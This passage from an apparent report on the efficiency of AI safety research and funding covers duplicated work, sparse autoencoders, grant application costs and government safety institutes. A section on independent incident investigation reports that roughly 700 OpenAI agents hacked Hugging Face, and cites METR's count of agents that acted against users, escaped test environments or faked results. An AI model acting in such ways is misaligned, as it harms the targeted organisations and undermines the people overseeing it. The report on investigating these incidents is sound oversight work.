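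These calculations assume that each team's success is independent of the other's. If both would fail for the same reason, the second adds nothing. In practice, the teams' chances are often partly linked. Suppose there is an even chance that a method can't work. If it can work, each team has a 0.6 chance of success, so a single team has a 0.3 chance overall. With two teams using the method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.42. Adding more teams can't raise the chance above 0.5.

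| What the second team does | Chance that somebody succeeds | Added by the second team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uses the same method, with independent chances | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Uses the same method, which has an even chance of being unworkable | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Uses a different method with only a 0.2 chance of success | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Would fail whenever the first team fails | 0.30 | 0 |

When a method might not work, it can be better for a second team to try a different one, even if it is less promising. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher made the general argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined scientists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. If each of them chooses the more promising method, nobody tries the other, even though the community would be better off dividing its efforts.

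Kitcher argued that ambition can lead researchers to divide themselves among methods when pure love of truth would not. Suppose nine teams use a method that has a 0.6 chance of yielding the answer, and only the first team to find it gets credit. A tenth team that joins them has about a 6% chance of being first. If it instead tries a rival method with an independent 0.2 chance of success, it has an 8% chance even if it loses whenever both methods work. A team that cares only about its reputation would therefore choose the less promising method, which is also what the community needs.

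Michael Strevens developed this into a defence of the priority rule, the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he argued that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so it makes sense to give the second discoverer little reward. Scientists then have a reason to choose projects where their work is likely to make a difference.

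The argument is weaker for AI safety in two respects. First, replication is valuable because it checks earlier work, but a strict priority rule rewards only the first result. Second, safety researchers at nonprofits depend more on grants and salaries than on credit for discoveries. If funders prefer familiar agendas, researchers have a reason to crowd into them regardless of the incentives the priority rule creates.

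### What races do to quality

The best evidence on races comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The deposit dates show when two teams were working on the same protein and which finished first. Hill and Stein (2025) used these records in *Scooped!* and found that losing mattered less than the priority rule implies. The losing team was slightly less likely to publish at all and received about 20% fewer citations, but its paper still got about 45% of the two teams' combined citations. Hill and Stein also surveyed biologists, who expected losing to matter more than it did.

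If the runner-up gets nearly half the credit, scientists have less reason to avoid a crowded project than Strevens's argument requires, so too many of them may work on the same projects.

Racing also lowers quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the database's objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Proteins that looked more important in advance attracted more competition, and teams finished those structures faster but with worse results. The pattern was weaker among scientists in large publicly funded programmes, who had less need to publish first, which suggests that racing caused much of the problem. Later teams often had to redo the work, so a race can cause duplication even after it ends.

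AI safety research has no equivalent of the protein database, and nobody has repeated this study there. But the conditions for rushing exist, because when a new model comes out, several groups want to publish the first test of it, and a careful test takes longer. AI safety researchers post early drafts and informal reports much more readily than biologists deposit unfinished structures, which may reduce the pressure somewhat.

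### Sparse autoencoders

In the autumn of 2023, two groups published almost the same method within weeks of each other. Both wanted to know what happens inside a language model. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller kind of network that tries to separate these features. It learns to copy the model's internal activity while using as few of its own units as possible at any one time. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

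**loss = squared error of the copy + α × total activity of the units**

A larger α forces the autoencoder to use fewer units but makes the copy less accurate. With luck, each unit then corresponds to one thing that a person can recognise.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked with two small open models and found, for example, a unit that responded only to apostrophes. When they removed it, the model became less likely to produce the "s" that usually follows. They also showed that their units were easier to interpret than those from older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers. In October, researchers at Anthropic reported similar findings from a tiny one-layer model.

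The Anthropic researchers knew that others were working on the same method. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the September paper, had earlier published an interim report on the method with other colleagues, and members of the September team had posted interim reports of their own. The Anthropic researchers called this work a parallel investigation. They credited Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one approach among several.

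The two groups studied different models and different parts of them, so their agreement made it less likely that the result was a quirk of one model. Neel Nanda, who belonged to neither team, then replicated Anthropic's experiment on another one-layer model. The main results held, but he also found that more than half of his units were active extremely rarely and that nearly all of these pointed in the same direction, which he couldn't interpret. He found evidence against having the autoencoder use the same weights to read features and to write them back, which Cunningham and colleagues had done to save memory. He published his trained autoencoders and a tutorial, which made it easier for others to start.

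So the early duplication seems to have been useful and took few resources. Less encouragingly, much of the field then took up the method before anyone had shown that it helped with safety.

Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in kinds of user requests that the detector had not been trained on. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a single direction in the model's activity and need very little compute. The team paused its basic research on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simpler methods did about as well on several tasks. These two results aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

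A different group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, built artificial data with known features for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may be easier or harder than this, but the result casts doubt on whether a unit that looks meaningful to a person corresponds to anything the model uses. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described his team's move from trying to understand models completely to methods it could test on concrete safety tasks.

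The 2023 papers and Nanda's replication all tested whether the method produced units that people could interpret. It did, and a tenth team running the same test would have got the same result. The weakness appeared only when researchers asked a different question or compared the method with something simpler. Sparse coding was still the second-largest agenda in Arb Research's 2025 review. Its 44 outputs probably include some of the critical papers, so it would be wrong to count them all as repeats. But if the method doesn't find the right features, the teams that relied on it could all fail for the same reason, and having many teams gives much less protection than it seems to.

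Publishing failed attempts would reduce duplicated work. Smith and colleagues released their negative result as an informal post because they didn't think it was suitable for a paper. Many teams in that situation release nothing, and the next team then tries the same thing.

### Investigating the same incident twice

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a report on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research. Their report is on both organisations' websites, and METR's version is titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).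 Someone counting publications might therefore count three reports instead of two.

Repeating an investigation can be valuable even when it finds nothing new. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a study would confirm it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%, and a second independent one raises it to 94%. If the second study relies on the same evidence and would repeat any error in the first, the probability stays at 80%.

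In this case, the outsiders also seem to have found something new. They concluded that roughly 700 agents had taken part, rather than the one or two people had previously assumed (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI was investigating at the same time and might have reached the same figure. But a company has an interest in how serious its own incident looks, so readers have more reason to believe a figure from outsiders.

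The check took little staff time. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, so the on-site work took at most 18 person-days, plus time for analysis and writing.

The outside assessment was also only partly independent. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, although they wrote that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited the period they examined, which was 7 to 13 July according to Fortune and 26 June to 13 July according to Redwood Research. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

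METR has since gone further, arguing that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The few most serious could justify two full investigations each, but investigating all 44 twice would be a poor use of scarce researchers. Governments face a similar choice when several of their institutes want to test the same model.

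### If the number of researchers doubled

Growth economists have a formula for how much crowding reduces the output of a larger research workforce. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, assumed that the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers, L, raised to a power λ (lambda). If existing knowledge and everything else stay the same:

**new ideas per year = constant × L^λ**

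If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the output. If λ is below 1, people increasingly get in each other's way as more join, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. With λ = 0.75, doubling the researchers raises output by about 68% (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68), and a single extra researcher adds three-quarters as much as the average researcher produces. At that value, McAleese's trend of 21% more technical safety staff each year would raise output by about 15% each year.

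| λ | Extra output from twice as many researchers |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 7% |

The value of 0.75 is an assumption economists use for convenience, not a measurement. For example, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses 1 for its main results and 0.75 as an alternative. Published estimates tend to be lower. *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent–R&D Ratio* (Kortum, 1993) gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.6. *Stepping on Toes in the Production of Knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines results from many studies and reports an average of around 0.2.

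There are good reasons not to take the value of 0.2 literally, though it would be discouraging for anyone founding a safety organisation if it were right. Most of the studies cover whole countries or industries. They often use patents to measure ideas, although companies differ in how much they patent and a single patent can be worth almost nothing or billions. Existing knowledge may also make new discoveries easier or harder, and this effect is difficult to separate from λ when research staff and knowledge grow together. If a study measures research by spending, some of the apparent crowding is just higher pay for scientists, as Goolsbee found.

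Even a perfect estimate of λ would include more than duplication. Output per person can also fall because later recruits are less able, because researchers have to share computers, or because the easiest problems have already been solved. Some of the duplication included in λ is also useful, since a replication makes an existing idea more reliable without adding a new one.

Nobody seems to have estimated λ for AI safety. It might be above 1 in a small field, where newcomers bring new skills and build tools that everyone else can use. It will probably fall as the field grows, because the fifty-eighth red-teaming paper is more likely to repeat earlier work than the first study of a new kind of failure.

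### Should new groups start by copying?

When arguing for more safety organisations, Hobbhahn suggested that a new group could spend about a year replicating other people's work, extending an existing agenda, or taking on projects that established groups wanted to hand over. He expected its staff to develop their own ideas afterwards.

One critic, responding to a programme for founding safety organisations, objected that Hobbhahn had left out the important option of spending the time on understanding the problem and forming new approaches. The critic argued that new groups already tend to choose popular topics because those have jobs, trained people and results that a funder can easily judge. In the critic's view, expecting a clear plan within a few months makes this worse, and simply helping more groups to start makes every topic a little easier to take up, so people still choose the easiest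 ones.

The critic also argued that six months of funding is too short for a group to look for original ideas. If the group picks something risky and has nothing to show at the end, it may have to close, so its staff choose something safer. The critic thought two years of guaranteed support was a more realistic minimum.

Hobbhahn's three suggestions have quite different effects on the field. Replicating a specific result provides a check that is often missing and is good training, because newcomers can compare their answer with a published one. Taking over a project from an established group frees experienced people for other work. The value of extending a popular agenda is doubtful, because it adds another team that will fail if the method fails and teaches newcomers to see the problem as everyone else does.

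The disagreement depends largely on whether groups do move on after a year. Staff who have learned one method, and whose grant reports describe progress with it, have good reasons to keep using it. But a group that has seen for itself where a popular method fails may be the best placed to think of a different one. Nanda's team replicated the work on sparse autoencoders, extended it, tested it against something simpler and then changed course. That team, though, had Google DeepMind's backing and didn't need a funder's permission. Nobody seems to have tracked how many new safety groups develop their own ideas.

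A funder could avoid some of the risk by paying a new group to replicate three named results that other people rely on, with a fixed end date. It could then support a period of exploration without first asking for a finished agenda. This costs more than six months of seed money. Somebody also has to find out which results matter and who has already checked them, which takes a fair amount of time in a field of 70 agendas.

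## What do applications, administration and coordination cost?

A new group that wants to replicate three important results still has to persuade someone to fund the work. Its staff write an application, reviewers read it, and administrators check the group, sign a contract and send the money. The group later reports on its work. None of this time is spent on research, although some of it helps direct money to better research.

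The grant round that grantmaking.ai ran in summer 2026 is a useful example because much of it took place in public. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that reduce existential risk from AI (*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, 2026). Applications opened on 29 June. Those submitted by 13 July would get a priority review, and the organisers aimed to make all decisions by 28 July. The reviewers were Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Marcus Abramovitch, a professional trader. Other users could comment on the applications, and Manifund sent out the money. Winners promised a brief public update every quarter.

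### 581 applications for 33 grants

The round attracted 581 applications and funded 33 projects, or one in every 17.6. Nobody seems to have recorded how long the applications took to write. If each took five hours, applicants would have spent 2,905 hours in total, or about 1.65 person-years at 1,760 hours a year. That is 88 hours per funded project.

**applicant hours per grant = hours per application × applications ÷ grants**

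The result depends entirely on the assumption about hours. The last column values applicants' time at $50 an hour, which is also an assumption.

| Hours per application | Hours per funded project | Total hours | Cost as a share of the $1m |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 9 | 291 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 18 | 581 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 35 | 1,162 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 88 | 2,905 | 14.5% |
| 10 | 176 | 5,810 | 29% |
| 20 | 352 | 11,620 | 58% |

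Five hours is probably too high for some applicants and too low for others. The organisers told people who had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that they could copy and paste their answers. Habryka (2023), in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, described a form designed to take one or two hours but admitted that nervous applicants often spend much longer.

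A shorter form can save applicants a lot of time even when the odds are just as poor. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants programme, not limited to AI, with a form that should take 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025). *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme received 654 applications and funded 42, or 15.6 applications per grant. If applicants kept to the suggested time, they spent a combined four to eight hours per grant.

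Not all of the 2,905 hours would otherwise have gone into safety research, since some applicants had other jobs and presumably wrote in the evening. Writing a proposal can also improve a plan, and a public application may attract another donor later. But the applications that never had a chance probably brought little benefit. Manifund says the organisers screened out 143 of the 581, which comes to 715 hours at five hours each.

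Clearer rules can prevent some of this. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder outside AI safety, runs a competition for a single $100 million grant. In 2019 it rejected 58% of 1,904 applications as invalid, many of them because they asked for far too little money. It then stated the required budget explicitly, and that problem disappeared. By 2025 only 23% of 869 applications were invalid, according to the foundation's *Percent of Total Applications Invalidated by Reason*.

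Reviewers spend much less time in total than applicants do. If the three reviewers at grantmaking.ai spent 20 minutes on each of the 438 applications that survived screening, they needed 146 hours between them. That is a twentieth of the time the applicants spent, if they spent five hours each, but it's still a lot of work for three people with other jobs. Reporting would take only 66 hours if every winner wrote two updates that took an hour each.

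### What scientists spend on proposals

The best measurement comes from Australian medical research. *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed researchers who had applied to the country's main medical funder in 2012. A proposal took an average of 34 working days. The paper estimated that all 3,727 proposals together took researchers 550 working years, worth about A$66 million in salaries. It found no sign that spending longer on a proposal made it more likely to succeed.

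About a fifth of the proposals won funding, so researchers spent roughly 170 working days for each grant. That is about 15 times the figure for grantmaking.ai at five hours per application. But the Australian grants were much larger and usually lasted several years, so researchers may have spent less time per dollar awarded. The estimate also relies on researchers' memories of how long they worked.

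*Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) explains why researchers can spend so much time on proposals. It treats funding as a contest in which everyone has to write a proposal but only the winners get a grant. A better proposal helps its author mainly by beating somebody else's. In this model, when a funder can support only a few proposals, the effort all the applicants put into writing them can be worth about as much as the research the programme funds. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, they may put in even more effort, and a programme with few awards can leave science worse off than no programme at all.

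A simpler textbook contest shows the mechanism. Suppose a grant is worth 100 hours of work to whoever wins it, and each applicant's chance of winning equals their share of the total hours spent applying. With two identical applicants, each does best by spending 25 hours, so together they use up half the grant's value. With ten, each does best by spending only nine hours, but together they use up 90% of its value.

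Gross and Bergstrom suggest choosing at random among proposals that meet a set standard, or funding people for what they have already done. A lottery would have suited the end of the grantmaking.ai round, when reviewers had endorsed 91 applications and had money for 33. Lotteries save applicants time by giving them less reason to polish a proposal that is already good enough, so one would have saved little time in that round unless applicants had known about it in advance.

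Competition for grants probably wastes less effort in AI safety than in medical research. Applicants have little room to outdo each other on a 15-minute form, and Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. The theory applies best to small open rounds with hundreds of applicants, and people without contacts depend on those rounds.

### Long forms and long waits

Applicants to AI safety funders face very different forms and delays. Most of the times below are the funders' own averages or targets.

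| Programme | What applicants submit | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants, up to $20,000 | Form, about 15 minutes | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants, up to $200,000 | Form, 45 minutes | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | One to three pages and a CV | First response within 21 days |
| grantmaking.ai, $5,000–$50,000 | Public application | 2–4 weeks |
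| Transformative AI Fund | Form | 6–8 weeks, currently longer |
| Lightcone Commons | Four required sections | 2 months after the deadline |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building call | Form | Within 3 months |
| SFF main round | Long form | 5 months after the deadline |

Lightcone Commons expected to announce its first recommendations around 23 October 2026 but had published no results by 1 November. One recipient, the forecasting company Manifold Markets, had already announced a grant of $275,000 by then. Habryka, who runs the platform, hopes that monthly rounds will eventually cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

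Estimates of application hours don't include the time spent waiting for a decision. A researcher without a salary may take another job before the decision arrives, and an organisation that needs the money to hire can't make firm offers until then. SFF partly solves this with Speculation Grants, which about 40 people can approve from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, while the main round was still under way.

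A longer application form may be justified. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF, argues that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with serious ones for reviewers' attention. AI writing tools make this problem worse because they reduce the applicant's work but not the reviewer's. Project Tailwind automatically filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated, and Lightcone Commons gives evaluators a score from Pangram, which detects AI-written text.

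The right length for an application depends on how much money is at stake. SFF had about 200 applications in 2026 and recommended $63 million. If each application took 20 hours, and applicants' time is valued at $50 an hour, applying would have cost $200,000, or 0.3% of the money. If the extra detail improved SFF's choices by even 1%, the benefit would exceed that cost. In the grantmaking.ai round, 20 hours per application would have cost more than half of what the round gave away.

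A funder can also ask for detail in two stages. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* describes an earlier small-grants programme that used short applications and asked for more information when it couldn't judge a proposal. The programme accepted that projects which were hard to explain briefly would suffer. If all 581 applicants to grantmaking.ai had spent one hour on a first form and the best 100 had spent another eight, the total would have been 1,381 hours, less than half the 2,905 hours that five hours each would take. The reviewers would also have known more about the projects they were likely to fund.

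### What does a 5% fee buy?

Lightcone Commons charges donors 5% on top of their grants. It keeps 3% and pays 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations a donor follows. The 3% covers contracts, payments and checks on recipients, and donors pay it even if they send the money themselves.

The platform expects to grant $45 million, on which the fee at the full rate would be $2.25 million. The actual fee will be lower because large donors get a discount and the platform waived the fee on the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly $2 million. The total could still be around $2 million, enough for more than 60 grants of the size grantmaking.ai made.

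In return, donors save time. The platform suggests allowing about 50 hours to choose projects personally, or about ten to choose between evaluators. For someone giving $100,000, following an evaluator costs an extra $2,000 and saves about 40 hours, or $50 for each hour saved, which seems cheap if the evaluator has good judgement. Someone giving $1 million would pay $500 for each hour saved, before any discount.

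Evaluators receive a 2% fee for work that takes at least 40 to 50 hours to start and another 20 to 30 in each later round. By 1 November 2026, 15 people had agreed to take part. At 40 to 50 hours each, they would spend 600 to 750 hours getting started. Some of them, such as Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, have full-time jobs in AI safety or closely related work, and the fee doesn't replace any research time they lose.

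Most other funders list no fee, but donors still pay for the staff. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety grants, including a share of its operations staff. If each person cost $250,000 a year, a figure assumed for illustration, the team would cost just under 2% of the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Manifund's own two staff would cost about 6% of the $8 million it expects to give. Small grants cost more to administer per dollar.

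### Running an organisation

Grantees also have running costs. Every employer needs accounts, payroll, insurance and somebody to read contracts, and most of this costs nearly as much for five people as for 15. Suppose it comes to $100,000 a year and each researcher costs $200,000, including computing. Administration would then add 10% to the $1 million cost of five researchers, but only 1% to the $10 million cost of 50 if nothing else changed. Most technical safety organisations are closer to five people than to 50.

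A new group can avoid some of this by joining a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants on the group's behalf and handles its payroll, accounts and legal duties. Sponsors in the United States commonly charge 5% to 10% of the grants they receive. At 8%, the five-person group would pay $80,000 instead of $100,000, and could start without waiting to register a charity. With these figures, running its own administration becomes cheaper once its budget passes $1.25 million, enough for about six people.

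Fundraising takes up the time of whoever can explain the research best, which in a small group is usually the founder. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes groups that answer the same questions on five funders' slightly different forms, then explain themselves again to each funder by email. A group with one-year grants must repeat this every year, while Epoch AI's three-year grant spares it two renewals.

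Larger organisations save on payroll and fundraising but need more management. Fifty people can form 1,225 pairs, and they can't all keep up with each other's work. If the 50-person group has a director and six team managers, and all seven spend half their time managing, management takes 3.5 person-years a year, or 7% of staff time. Adding the 1% for payroll and accounts brings the total to 8%. A five-person group also needs some management, so the larger group's overhead is probably still lower, but the difference is much smaller than the drop from 10% to 1% suggests.

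At the funder Coefficient Giving, 119 of the 217 staff work on grants. The other 98, or 45%, work on operations, communications, partnerships and similar tasks. Many of them make the grantmakers more productive, but a funder that grows has to hire more people for these tasks as well as more people to choose grants.

### Seventy-eight pairs of funders

Funders also spend time finding out what other funders are doing. A group of n funders forms n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the 13 on Manifund's list form 78, and a fourteenth would add 13. If every pair had a one-hour call each month, with one person on each side, the calls would take 1,872 hours of staff time a year, a little over one person-year.

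Most pairs of funders have little reason to talk. A programme for academic research and one that pays for career changes will rarely get the same applicants. Nearly every funder needs to know what Coefficient is funding, but that takes 12 conversations, not 78. People also carry information between funders. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and Lowe Lundin, the head of the Transformative AI Fund, is an evaluator at Lightcone Commons.

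A hub where each funder records its plans and decisions replaces most of the remaining contacts, reducing 78 links to 13. But Lightcone Commons has about two full-time staff, and all those calls would take only one person-year, so saving calls can't justify a hub by itself. A better reason is that funders can share applications and evaluations, so that applicants write one form and ten donors don't each check the same project.

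Lightcone Commons has imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and sent applicants instructions for updating them. If it imported 300 applications (an invented number), and updating each one took an hour instead of the five hours needed to write another, applicants would save 1,200 hours.

Outsiders can't yet tell whether the import has worked, because Lightcone Commons hasn't published its grantees or how many came from imported applications. The best test would be whether it funds the 58 or more projects that reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed but didn't fund. If it funds a good number of them, the import will have given those projects a second chance with almost no extra work for the applicants. If it funds none, its evaluators may have disagreed with the first reviewers or been too busy to read applications that weren't written for them.

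Shared applications have drawbacks too. When applying takes almost no effort, people will apply for more things, and evaluators will have more to read. Lightcone Commons tries to limit this by having staff rate every application first and by not requiring evaluators to look at them all. Applicants may also use several hubs. One applicant can now have a page on Manifund, a profile on grantmaking.ai and an application at Lightcone Commons, and somebody has to keep all three up to date.

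The platforms may not last, either. The team behind grantmaking.ai hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but by 1 November it hadn't announced a second round. An out-of-date shared database would do little to help donors tell whether a project still needs money.

### SFF's 2026 round

SFF's 2026 round went badly for some of the people who worked on it. SFF recruits part-time recommenders instead of having permanent grantmakers choose its grants. The recommenders enter the value they see in giving each applicant different amounts of money, and software turns these values into grants. One of the six recommenders on the main track described the experience in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026).

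SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took this recommender much longer. One task was to glance at and score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each. The applications were so long that the recommender probably didn't read any in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. The software had many bugs and sometimes deleted their notes. Some recommenders had also entered values that didn't match what they believed.

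Staff at SFC disputed parts of this. They said recommenders had to form an opinion on only 50 proposals and could divide the work among themselves. The number of proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year. The staff found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text, and offered to help restore them. Another recommender from the round agreed with the criticism. A commenter used to NIH applications of more than 100 pages found SFF's form much easier.

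The critic still thought SFF's choices were probably worth more than half as much as a better system's would be on the same budget. This is only a guess, made before the funders had decided. But even a 10% loss in value would far exceed the administrative costs. Twelve recommenders working 100 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $120,000, whereas 10% of $63 million is more than $6 million.

SFF's other problem was misleading communication about who had the final say on grants. SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to arrange, and can refuse to arrange any whose risks it thinks outweigh the benefits, according to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). In 2026, SFC asked nine outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the research group FAR AI, for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Some of SFC's messages wrongly implied that this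 panel could veto grants.

SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, later acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said SFC had declined to arrange some grants that evaluators had recommended. SFF withdrew one published recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements, and the published total fell by about $1.4 million in two weeks.

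Applicants and reviewers had therefore spent time on projects that SFC would not support. SFC could have avoided some of this by announcing its limits before anyone applied, as MacArthur did with its budget rule. Advising on proposals also takes outside organisations' time. If all nine spent half an hour on each proposal, they used up to 158 hours in total. Organisations that know a subject well enough to advise on it may also be competing for the same money.

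The round's troubles don't show that the basic method is unworkable, and Lightcone Commons is using a similar one with fewer compulsory tasks.

### When an administrator closes

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI companies, created an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. Observer (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave the fund $1 million in 2024. The forum had the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, administer the money. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum took over the administration.

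After the change, the fund announced more grantees in December 2025 but none in the first ten months of 2026. It now says it will spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. Meridian's closure may have contributed, but the fund had already distributed most of its money, which is enough on its own to explain a wind-down.

Using an outside administrator makes sense for a fund of this size, because $10 million over several years can't pay for many staff. But if the administrator closes, the fund has to move its contracts, payments and records. Research groups with a fiscal sponsor face the same risk. Nobody seems to have published how much time the forum spent on the change or whether any grantee had to wait for money.

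### Too few people to choose grants

Manifund's staff estimates add up to about 140 full-time equivalents at the 13 funders, including 75 at Coefficient Giving. The funders together expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, or about $13 million per full-time equivalent. The staff count leaves out part-time evaluators but includes some people who never assess a grant.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It has therefore shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. BlueDot also takes 12 days on average to decide on career transition grants, which average about $59,000.

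A shortage of grantmakers favours large grants. If a grantmaker needs a week to investigate either a $200,000 project or a $20 million one, they can move a hundred times as much money by choosing the larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Small projects then depend on funders such as BlueDot, or on volunteers and part-time reviewers. Faster decisions save everyone time, but nobody has shown whether they are worse.

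New funders hire from the same small group of people. The OpenAI Foundation hired Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences and Jacob Trefethen, a managing director at Coefficient. Trefethen was hired as head of life sciences and disease cures, so his move is better evidence of competition for experienced grantmakers in general than of a loss to AI safety. The foundation was advertising another 15 jobs in November, at least two of them in its AI resilience programme.

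Part-time evaluators increase the number of people who can assess applications, but many already work in AI safety. Ryan Kidd, for example, runs MATS, so reading applications takes him away from training researchers. The team at grantmaking.ai wants to find new grantmakers by letting people review applications in public, and it set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. This could bring in people whom existing funders would never have hired, though it will take years to learn whether the projects they choose are good.

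Not everyone agrees that grantmakers are the main shortage. During the grantmaking.ai round, someone replying to a prospective applicant suggested that there was plenty of money but few great applications. However, the round couldn't fund every endorsed project, which suggests otherwise. And although Coefficient said in September that it was hiring aggressively, its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October. It was still accepting general expressions of interest, so it may lack suitable candidates rather than vacancies.

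## Do government AI safety institutes repeat each other's work?

Government institutes also need scarce experts and spend time on coordination. Unlike grantmakers, they also risk duplicating tests, because several of them want to test the same few AI models. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, belong to a network in which they compare their testing methods. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first joint guidance for outside testers, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and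 open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The table shows when each member's institute or office started and what the member did in the network's third joint test, published in July 2025.

| Member | Started | Part in the third joint test |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2023 | Led and ran the cybersecurity tests |
| United States | 2023 | Not listed as a participant |
| Japan | 2024 | Checked English results, translated tasks |
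| Singapore | 2024 | Led the tests on data leaks and fraud |
| European Union (AI Office) | 2024 | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | 2024 | Translated tasks, analysed cybersecurity transcripts |
| South Korea | 2024 | Tried different settings, translated tasks |
| France | 2025 | Wrote new tasks, tried different settings |
| Australia | Announced 2025 | Ran cybersecurity tests, translated tasks |
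| Kenya | Unclear | Wrote new tasks, translated tasks |

Australia took part in the second joint test before it had an institute. It used researchers from existing bodies such as Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A country can therefore contribute to shared testing without founding a new organisation.

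### Unequal budgets, different jobs

The American centre gets $10 million a year, part of the $55 million that Congress gave its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for AI research and measurement, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute. Comparable figures for the other members are hard to find.

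The gap may widen, because in October 2026 the British government promised its institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even spread over three years, that would be about $54 million a year, more than five times what the American centre gets. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

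Most of this money is probably new to AI safety, since a finance ministry was unlikely to give it to a safety nonprofit instead. Britain's $80 million a year is more than any funder on Manifund's list gave in 2025 except Coefficient Giving.

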